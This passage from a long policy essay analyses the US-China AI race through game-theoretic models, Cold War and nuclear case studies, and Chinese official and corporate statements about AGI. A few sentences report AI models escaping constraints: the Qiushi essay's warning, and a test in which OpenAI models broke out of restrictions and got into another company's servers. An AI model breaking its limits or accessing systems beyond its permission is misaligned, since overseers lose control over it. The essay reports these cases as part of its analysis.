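| Below about 1.6 | Races whatever its rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Does what it expects its rival to do |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses whatever its rival does |

These are again the committed racer, the conditional racer and the committed abstainer, who differ only in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners is then less likely to bring victory.

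Suppose that one country is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2. The leader pauses regardless of what the other does, because it will probably win safely anyway. The other country races because that is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". If the United States is the leader, pausing could be sensible for it and still not lead China to pause, even though both governments fear catastrophe equally.

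In this model, a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and if both pause, one of them still wins safely. The model therefore compares careful development with careless development, and applies less to a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both countries, and leave to future work the possibility that governments disagree about how bad it would be.

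### Information about capabilities

A government can also be unsure how far its rival has got. Better information about the rival's progress can start a race, even though it seems likely to calm one by preventing exaggerated fears.

In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, competitors race to build AI. Each chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and whoever performs best always wins. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), when enmity is high, the race in this model is more dangerous if both sides can see each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

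Two countries that know they are close will cut corners on safety to get ahead. Suppose that complete safety lowers a country's performance by one unit, and that a country whose rival wins safely gets a tenth of what the winner gets. If the leader is ahead by 0.9 units or more, it chooses complete safety. If it is ahead by 0.45, it chooses half the maximum level of safety, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it is ahead by 0.09, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

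Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck, so the better performer does not always win. A country then gains less by cutting corners, and openness becomes safer. Openness still makes close rivals more reckless, but less so than before, and countries that discover they are far apart compete less. In their main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if small advantages are decisive enough that a performance lead of 0.1 gives its holder more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. The safest condition is one in which countries do not know even their own capabilities, since they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help them.

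Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was far behind and give way. Instead, fear of the illusory "missile gap" that Harris described led the United States to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. Accurate information might have prevented much of that build-up. Sputnik, the first satellite, was a real and public achievement by a close rival, and its launch in October 1957 made the country hurry. The first American satellite followed four months later.

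These examples fit the model only roughly, because the missile build-up involved a country buying more weapons, while the model is about giving up safety to invent something first. Still, they are a reason for caution about proposals for openness in AI. If developers published their model weights, as Triolo suggests, each side would see how close the other is. That would be reassuring if one country were far ahead, but it might speed up a close race in which a small lead seemed decisive.

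Information about a rival's intentions has different effects from information about its capabilities. In the models of capabilities, both countries want to win and each knows how much the other wants it. Learning that a rival is close gives a government a stronger reason to hurry, but learning that the rival would rather not race gives it a reason to slow down, if the rival can expect it to do so. Evidence that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones therefore doesn't weaken the case for finding out what Beijing wants, and may make it more urgent.

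A government's fears about its rival's intentions can also determine how much it reveals about its own capabilities. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and a great power that might attack it. A fearful great power attacks if it thinks the country is armed, while a greedy one, which wants the country's resources, attacks if it thinks the country is unarmed. If the small country knew that the great power was fearful, it would invite inspectors whenever it had no weapons, and if it knew that the great power was greedy, it would display any weapons it had. When it does not know, secrecy may be its best protection, because the right amount of doubt deters a greedy power without alarming a fearful one enough to make it attack. Compulsory inspections would then cause attacks that secrecy had prevented. Baliga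 and Sjöström suggest that Saddam Hussein, who had such weapons in the early 1990s but not later, may have concealed the truth both times for reasons of this kind.

Beijing could face the same problem with AI. A frightened United States might try to sabotage a Chinese programme that it learned was close to superintelligence, and an ambitious one might press its advantage if it learned that China was far behind. A Chinese government that wanted only to be safe could therefore have good reason to hide its progress, so secrecy about AI is weak evidence that China is racing for dominance.

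## Whether one state can know another's intentions

Evidence about Beijing's aims can change American strategy only if outsiders can get it and have reason to believe it. Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame argues that great powers almost never know enough about each other's intentions to trust one another. He made the case in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (*International Security*, winter 2014/15) and developed it in his 2021 book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*.

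Rosato defines a state's intentions as its plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. His argument therefore applies best to how Beijing would treat the United States if it could act as it liked. It applies less to what Beijing believes about AI or is funding now, which may be easier to find out.

### Why Rosato thinks intentions stay hidden

Only a few people know a government's plans for war, and they want to keep them secret. Rosato notes in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a short version of his argument, that this is true even in the United States, where officials can lie if pressed. Outsiders have to rely on indirect clues, and he thinks all of them are poor.

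A state's words are poor evidence of its intentions, because a state that plans an attack may try to look harmless and a peaceful one may try to look dangerous to deter attack. Even sincere statements can be hard to interpret. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) is an exchange about an article that used Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing's aims have not changed. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to criticize it. Another critic argues that even if China's aims are the same, it has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger.

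Rosato thinks a state's political system doesn't reveal much about its intentions either. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that wants only security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. He also doesn't think a shared ideology creates trust. His main example is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers, though many historians would not call Imperial Germany liberal.

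Rosato is equally sceptical that states' actions reveal their intentions. He argues that states rarely disarm enough to reassure anyone, because disarming would leave them exposed. The types of weapons a state holds are a poor guide because great powers need a mixture, and it is hard to say which weapons are defensive. Delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on this. Joining an institution reveals little because powerful states can break its rules. Past conduct is a good guide only if the same leaders still have the same goals in the same circumstances.

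Like Mearsheimer, Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to know than present ones. In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book, he also rejects the idea that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one.

Irfan (2023) reviews Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. According to the review, Rosato tests his theory on five relationships in which other scholars thought great powers had come to trust each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds serious mistrust in all five, and he expects relations between the United States and China to resemble them. He argues that Britain and the Soviet Union stopped competing because they lacked the resources to continue. Irfan replies that a Soviet Union too weak to compete had arguably stopped being a great power, so its behaviour may reveal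 little about how great powers treat each other.

### How much confidence is enough

Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security* a year after his article, and he answered them. All four had argued in earlier work that some kinds of evidence are informative about a state's intentions. Glaser had emphasised a state's military policy, Kydd its costly signals, Haas its ideology and Owen its liberal institutions.

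One of Rosato's main reasons for distrusting indirect evidence is that it is compatible with both peaceful and aggressive plans. But such evidence can still be much more likely if a state has one kind of plan than the other. Whether the evidence is good enough to rely on depends on the decision it informs.

In the earlier example, racing was the better choice for Washington only if the chance that China was a committed racer was above 40 percent. Suppose Washington first puts that chance at 60 percent. It then sees Beijing do something that 60 percent of conditional racers would do, but only 20 percent of committed racers would. The chance that China is a committed racer then falls to about 33 percent, so Washington should now hold back. The evidence has changed the best decision, even though Washington is still far from certain of China's aims and Rosato could fairly say that it does not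 trust Beijing.

Rosato's pessimism is more convincing when a mistake would be disastrous. In the version where the loss from holding back against a committed racer was 100 and the threshold fell to 4 percent, Washington would need evidence 36 times as likely to come from a conditional racer as from a committed one, but the evidence in the example is only three times as likely. Four independent pieces of evidence of the same quality would be enough, because together they would be 81 times as likely. But they might not be independent, since a government that wanted to deceive its rival could produce all four.

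### Costly signals

Kydd addresses the problem of deception by looking for actions that a deceiver would not want to copy. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. An act that reveals intentions in this way is called a costly signal.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs. Two governments choose twice between cooperating and competing, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. A government of either type gets 0 if both compete and −1 if it cooperates while the other competes. A conditional racer gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it competes alone, and for a committed racer these two payoffs are swapped.

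How much the first round reveals depends on how its stakes compare with those of the second. Suppose each government thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is a conditional racer. If the first round is worth less than two-thirds as much as the second, a committed racer will cooperate at first so that it can exploit a trusting rival later, and its cooperation reveals little. If the first round is worth more than twice as much as the second, even a conditional racer will be too afraid to cooperate. Between those limits, conditional racers can cooperate while committed racers compete, so each government learns which type the other is.

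The limits get closer together as trust falls:

| Chance that the other is a conditional racer | Lowest first-round stakes that expose a committed racer | Highest first-round stakes that a conditional racer will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% of the second round | 200% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

Some suitable first step always exists, which is why Kydd thinks peaceful states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But in the bottom row of the table, the states would have to find a step worth between 10 and 11 percent of the main decision, and nobody can measure the stakes of an arms control agreement that precisely. The method also requires concessions that are small compared with what comes later. A pause in AI development that could decide who reaches superintelligence first would be too risky to serve as a first step.

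Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having people play the game for money. As the model predicted, cooperation was a more reliable sign of peaceful preferences when the first-round stakes were higher. Players with peaceful preferences made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second round, and nearly 85 percent when they were twice as high as those in the second. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high.

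But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. Even with high initial trust and the best stakes, only 54 percent of peaceful pairs cooperated in the second round. With low trust, 60 to 80 percent failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Many players were so suspicious that they earned less than they could have. In one high-trust version, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents and competing earned 65, yet many peaceful players still competed.

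The participants were individuals playing for small sums who could not talk to each other or consult experts. Governments have more information but also more to lose. The experiment suggests that costly signals can reduce mistrust without removing it, and that they help least when the two sides start out very suspicious.

### What leaders and spies look at

A costly signal is useful only if the other government notices it and interprets it correctly. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge their rivals' intentions. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the judgments were correct.

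Political leaders often relied on personal impressions and existing beliefs to judge another state's intentions. In 1987 and 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. These steps required sacrifices, and they helped change Ronald Reagan's mind about Soviet aims. But Reagan also gave great weight to how much he liked Gorbachev after four summits, and to small favours such as exit permits for people on a list Reagan had given him. Reagan's first defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, knew about the same steps but did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

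The same habits could make leaders too trusting. Neville Chamberlain relied on Hitler's private assurances and on his own impressions of the man, and did not conclude that German aims were extremely hostile until Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat who had distrusted Germany from the start, had read its earlier actions as signs of hostility.

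Intelligence services paid more attention to weapons, which they had the expertise to count. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American estimates during the Cold War were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predictions as evidence of those intentions.

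Yarhi-Milo's findings count against the claim that governments always assume the worst, since Reagan and Chamberlain did not. But they give less reason to hope that governments judge other states' intentions correctly. If the pattern holds for AI, American intelligence agencies will tend to infer China's aims from its chips and data centres, while presidents trust their impressions of Xi Jinping. A specialist could be right about China's aims and still fail to persuade the agencies or the president.

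### The Manhattan Project after Germany scaled back

The American atomic bomb project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. German leaders were as hostile as the scientists believed, but they were not racing. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

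The Americans did not know this. A committee overseeing the Manhattan Project warned in August 1943 that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable bomb first. Reliable evidence came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who called the documents "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

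The project did not slow down. In *“Always” the target?*, Makhijani (1995) writes that the discovery "made no difference", because the effort had gained its own momentum. Officials had secretly spent enormous sums and needed something to show for the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the mobilisation of the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

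Officials had also considered other uses for the bomb. As early as May 1943, they discussed dropping it on a Japanese fleet, partly because they thought Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left the project in December 1944, though almost all of his colleagues stayed. The Nuclear Museum lists Groves's remark among Rotblat's reasons for leaving, along with the discovery that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb.

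This is a strong example of knowledge that went unused, but weaker evidence that the Americans behaved irrationally, since they were still fighting Japan and the bomb might shorten that war. Similarly, if Washington started an AI programme because it feared China and then learned that China was not racing, officials might keep the programme going for its commercial or military value.

Success in judging one rival did not make American intelligence reliable about the next. Houghton recounts in a University of Maryland dissertation on atomic intelligence that American officials thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

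### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. In a special estimate that December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have their first ten operational ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or three years of them.

| Date | Estimate of Soviet ICBM strength |
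|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between 1960 and 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already operational |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later historical accounts of 1961 | Four launchers at Plesetsk, plus two at a test range |

Despite his boasts, Khrushchev did not want to pay for a large missile force yet. His first ICBM, the R-7, needed a huge launch site and hours of preparation. He deployed only a few and waited for a better missile.

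Some Americans had reason to doubt the forecasts before 1961. U-2 spy planes flew over parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and found no large ICBM deployment. President Eisenhower was sceptical of the gap and rejected much of the extra spending that the Gaither Report recommended. But the flights were secret, so he could not use their photographs to answer his critics publicly. Satellite photographs, which the United States first recovered in August 1960, were the main reason for the sharp revision in September 1961.

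That knowledge had only a limited effect on the build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more submarine missiles and for money to double production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The administration later settled on 1,000 Minutemen. The journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara agreed with White House advisers who thought a few hundred would be enough, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could safely propose to Congress.

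The case supports both sides. Eisenhower's better information helped him resist a crash programme, so knowledge affected policy. Under Kennedy, domestic politics helped keep the build-up going after the reason for it had gone. Even an accurate count was ambiguous, since a small force could have meant that Khrushchev did not want a race or that he was waiting for better missiles before joining one. The Soviet Union built a much larger force later in the decade and overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970. Historians cannot easily tell how much of that growth was a response to American missiles.

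### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

In this case, the United States was the side that stopped. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. It came into force in March 1975 with no system of inspections.

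The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme instead. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid military research, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

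The United States may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American agencies had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, one part of the American government made it harder for Moscow to believe a true message from another part.

Nixon's decision was also a weaker signal than it looked. His advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so even an aggressive American government might have given them up. In Kydd's terms, the stakes may have been too low for the decision to show Moscow much about American aims.

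Alibek learned more in December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites. He later said that the visit convinced him there was no American weapons programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report that there was one. The Soviet Union collapsed that month, and in April 1992 Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme. The change of government seems to have mattered much more to that decision than anything the delegation learned.

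But it is not clear that Soviet leaders would have stopped in the 1970s if they had believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how scientists won money for molecular biology by telling the military that it could produce new weapons. The leaders may have been willing to stop if the United States did, but misread American restraint, or they may have intended to continue whatever the United States did.

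The United States also knew little about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got their first detailed account from inside Biopreparat only in 1989, when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty on a large scale for more than a decade.

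Soviet cheating on biological weapons is a strong reason to distrust a Chinese promise on AI that nobody can check. It does not show that the United States should have kept its own biological weapons. American nuclear weapons limited what Moscow could gain by cheating, and Washington did not restart its programme when it learned of the cheating. Whether a country could survive similar cheating on AI depends on whether superintelligence would give the cheater a decisive advantage.

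### China's nuclear build-up

For decades China kept a small nuclear force, apparently meant only for retaliation. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) reports a Pentagon estimate of about 400 Chinese ICBMs. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find roughly 300 missile silos under construction. The silos were clearly visible, but analysts still disagree about their purpose.

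Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, used Chinese-language sources to examine how Chinese strategists see the security dilemma. Fravel and his co-authors call it entangled because developments in non-nuclear weapons are making China worry about its nuclear forces. Chinese strategists fear that American missile defences and precise conventional missiles could together destroy China's ability to retaliate. They also worry that new low-yield American warheads and a changing balance of conventional forces in the region make limited American nuclear use more likely. The researchers found little evidence that China had abandoned its strategy of retaliation, and they argue that China needs a larger force to carry out that strategy.

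Other specialists put more weight on politics. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, notes that Chinese officials increasingly want China and the United States to stabilise political relations before they discuss nuclear issues. He doubts that technical worries about retaliation fully explain the build-up, and thinks Chinese leaders also expect a larger arsenal to make the United States treat China with more respect.

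American limits on missile defence might slow China's build-up if China mainly fears for its ability to retaliate, but would achieve less if it mainly wants political leverage. Experts have narrowed the possible explanations and shown which policies depend on them, but they have not settled which explanation is correct. Nor can they rule out Rosato's worry that Beijing, even if it built the force out of fear, will later use it for coercion.

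So far the research has had little visible effect on American conduct. The Trump administration has planned a much larger missile defence system. Analysts at CEPA, a Washington think tank, cite the system as an example of the American decisions that most influence China's nuclear posture. Its supporters may have read the same research and decided, against the specialists' advice, that protection is worth a Chinese reaction.

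### Whether the cases are a fair sample

Either side can choose historical cases that fit its view. Critics of racing tend to cite the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, while people who distrust arms control prefer Soviet biological weapons. These cases are also famous partly because a build-up happened. Historians have much less to write about when a government learns that its rival is not racing and quietly cancels a programme, so the well-known races probably make governments seem to ignore good information more often than they do.

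Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, show that rivals can learn enough about each other to stop. Both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons, and each was suspicious of the other. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency to inspect nuclear sites in both. Neither built a bomb. But their conditions were easier than those the United States and China would face if both believed that superintelligence was close. Argentina and Brazil had recently replaced military governments with civilian ones, and neither expected the other to gain permanent dominance.

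## What is known of China's aims in advanced AI

Americans who want to know what China is trying to do in AI have to rely on official documents, leaked remarks, budgets and visible behaviour, without the kind of mutual inspections that Argentina and Brazil could make of each other's nuclear sites. A five-year plan is evidence about the Communist Party's leaders, while a founder's talk to investors is evidence about one company. Anyone who treats both as evidence about "China" can find support for almost any conclusion.

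### The picture in early 2025

In early 2025 ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer's best evidence about the government was that the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, had stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* in spring 2023. The phrase can mean AGI, but the Skeptic replied that it can also mean general-purpose AI, which merely does more than one kind of task. Party media usually explain announcements of this importance, and a couple of months later an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, explained the phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI.

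Government funding also supported the Skeptic's view. China's industry ministry had made AGI a priority in a funding round, along with the metaverse and humanoid robots. But the projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. An earlier state "megaproject" in AI had spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.

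The Believer made the better case about companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that "our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case overall, especially about the government, but also considered the question flawed because founders, investors and officials in China wanted different things.

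ChinaTalk named two possible signs of a change: the government or major investors radically concentrating their resources, and a new tone in their public statements. Their tone has since changed more than their use of resources.

### What the leadership is planning

The government's main AI policy is still the "AI+" programme, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. It has no single budget. One of its targets is for more than 70 percent of relevant users to adopt AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

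One of the AI+ programme's six areas is science and technology, which includes automated research and engineering. AI developers hope to use automated research to build better AI, which makes the joke by ChinaTalk's Skeptic that AI+ means "AI + literally anything but AGI" less convincing now. An official could support the programme because they want AI to improve itself, or only because they want faster progress in chemistry.

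The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, also mostly concerns industry. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the plan makes "embodied AI" a target industry, meaning robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world. The Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, such as chips, machine tools and basic software. AGI was not on the list, which suggests that the leadership worried more about losing access to foreign technology than about losing a race to AGI. But the plan would help with a later sprint to AGI, which would also need chips, even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

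Two older goals help explain these choices. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI to a long history of treating science as a way to develop the country and build up the state. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A government with both goals would want a great deal of AI but would also have reason to fear AI it could not control.

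### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay in a magazine on internet policy, listing six risks from AI. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives them in his order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system and ideology.
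2. AI could make cyberattacks much easier. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this change.
3. Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users could leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI could use "national security" as an excuse to deny the technology to others.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws could make society harder to govern.
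6. AI could transform warfare and give the advantage to whichever side had the better algorithms.

The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Most of the risks he described involve people using AI against the Chinese state, or foreign governments keeping it from China. He also wrote that China should seize the opportunities of AI and guard against its dangers. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported on the essay alongside China's refusal to slow AI development.

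The essay is good evidence of what the security services worry about, because warning of threats to the Party is their job, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to the priorities of the whole leadership. An economic minister writing about AI would probably have begun with manufacturing. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) notes that Chen linked AI governance to the national security part of the five-year plan.

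### The Qiushi essay

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, published a stronger warning. Qing (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

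There are several reasons to doubt that the essay announced a new policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence that need not involve AI improving itself. The warning about survival is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water systems, export controls and poor countries' lack of computing power.

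Qing did not call for a slowdown either. The essay recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing's reason is that rival powers can agree on little at present. The proposals are less urgent than one might expect from someone who thought AI would soon threaten humanity, but they may reflect what seemed possible more than how serious the danger seemed.

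Other official and semi-official publications suggest that the warning was not an isolated remark:

- In January 2026 People's Daily (2026) published a conversation with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said it would be better to slow down a little and make superintelligence safe than to rush and put humanity in danger.
- In July Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their restrictions and got into another company's servers. The commentary, on Qiushi's website, described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real. It also insisted that the answer was better governance and not a refusal to develop AI.
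- In September the government published a new version of its AI safety framework. Zhang (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, interviewed the AI policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe, who said that the framework names loss of control as a risk.
- On 27 November Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning about survival in a shorter version of the November essay. The repetition adds no independent evidence, but editors who regretted the sentence could easily have cut it.

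Together these publications make it hard to argue that Chinese officials regard loss of control as an American fantasy. They are weaker evidence of what those officials would do. A government that believes AI could escape human control might slow down, but it would also have to believe that AI could become extremely powerful, and Aschenbrenner expected that belief to make Beijing race. The Qiushi essay is therefore evidence against the claim that China's leaders will never take superintelligence seriously. Both Aschenbrenner's forecast and the hope for a joint slowdown depend on them taking it seriously.

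### How far to trust official texts

Chinese policy slogans are often vague on purpose. Qing's essay, for example, calls for balancing development and security, which nearly every Chinese official could endorse. The central government sets a broad direction, and ministries and provinces decide what it means in practice. ChinaTalk found that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had announced AGI initiatives, but that the details emphasised health care, urban management and self-driving cars. Local officials may have used the term AGI because it was fashionable.

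Another problem is that censorship hides what people think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read blog post about living with superhuman AI, written in September 2026 by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu suggested that superhuman AI might lead to communism, then broke off because he was worried about the censors. If writers avoid even hopeful remarks about communism, the absence of a public debate about racing to superintelligence is weak evidence of what people think.

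What the censors allow may be more informative. If Beijing had made superintelligence a secret national priority, it might want to suppress speculation about a race with the United States, so free discussion of such a race would be mild evidence against a secret project. But outsiders often cannot tell whether the state, an editor or the writer removed a sensitive passage, and the censors might not know about a secret project.

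Still, some official texts are more credible than promises to foreign diplomats, which are easy to make, because the Party uses them to tell its own officials what to do. The instructions to use AI in factories and hospitals, which Sheehan cited when he discussed a possible secret project, are fairly good evidence of what the government is doing now. But they are poor evidence of what it would do with a large lead in AI, because local officials do not need instructions about that.

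### What the laboratories want

The evidence about companies is more direct. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors in DeepSeek, and minutes of the meeting leaked in July. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he considers AGI the only problem worth solving now. He called it the company's "main quest" and said that nearly all its resources would go to exploring the limits of intelligence. He thinks the way to reach AGI is to build models that keep learning after training, but he admitted that DeepSeek does not yet know how.

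According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg could not confirm that the leaked posts were authentic, but people familiar with the matter said that Liang paused a new round of fundraising partly because the reports frustrated him. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported the central point in May, before the leak, saying that Liang was telling investors he would put AGI research ahead of making money.

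Founders often exaggerate their ambitions when raising money, so Liang's words alone would prove little, but his actions support them. Momentum Works puts the fundraising round at 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, and reports that Liang provided 40 percent of it himself. He also told investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. Someone who mainly wanted a profitable chatbot business would be unlikely to act this way, though Liang may also expect AGI to make him rich.

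The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Liang also did not sound as if he thought he had only a few months to win. He said that DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and can choose their own projects for about half their time. He expected the United States to keep its lead for now, and China to make AI cheap for the whole world.

Other laboratories have become more open about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". CNBC (2026) quotes Yao, who came to Tencent from OpenAI, as saying his personal goal is to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China. It also describes researchers hired from Silicon Valley as bringing the American vision with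 them. Thompson says Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help.

Not all of these goals amount to a race for world domination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's ultimate goal is AGI, which he expects to do more than 80 percent of what humans can do. He reasoned that wages make up half of the world economy, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may be working towards very powerful systems without expecting the first one to determine the future.

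Some Chinese executives are more sceptical or think the dangers are far away. CNBC notes that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to reach that point. At least some of the calm in Chinese industry may therefore come from having less advanced AI than American companies.

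### The gap between the Party and the companies

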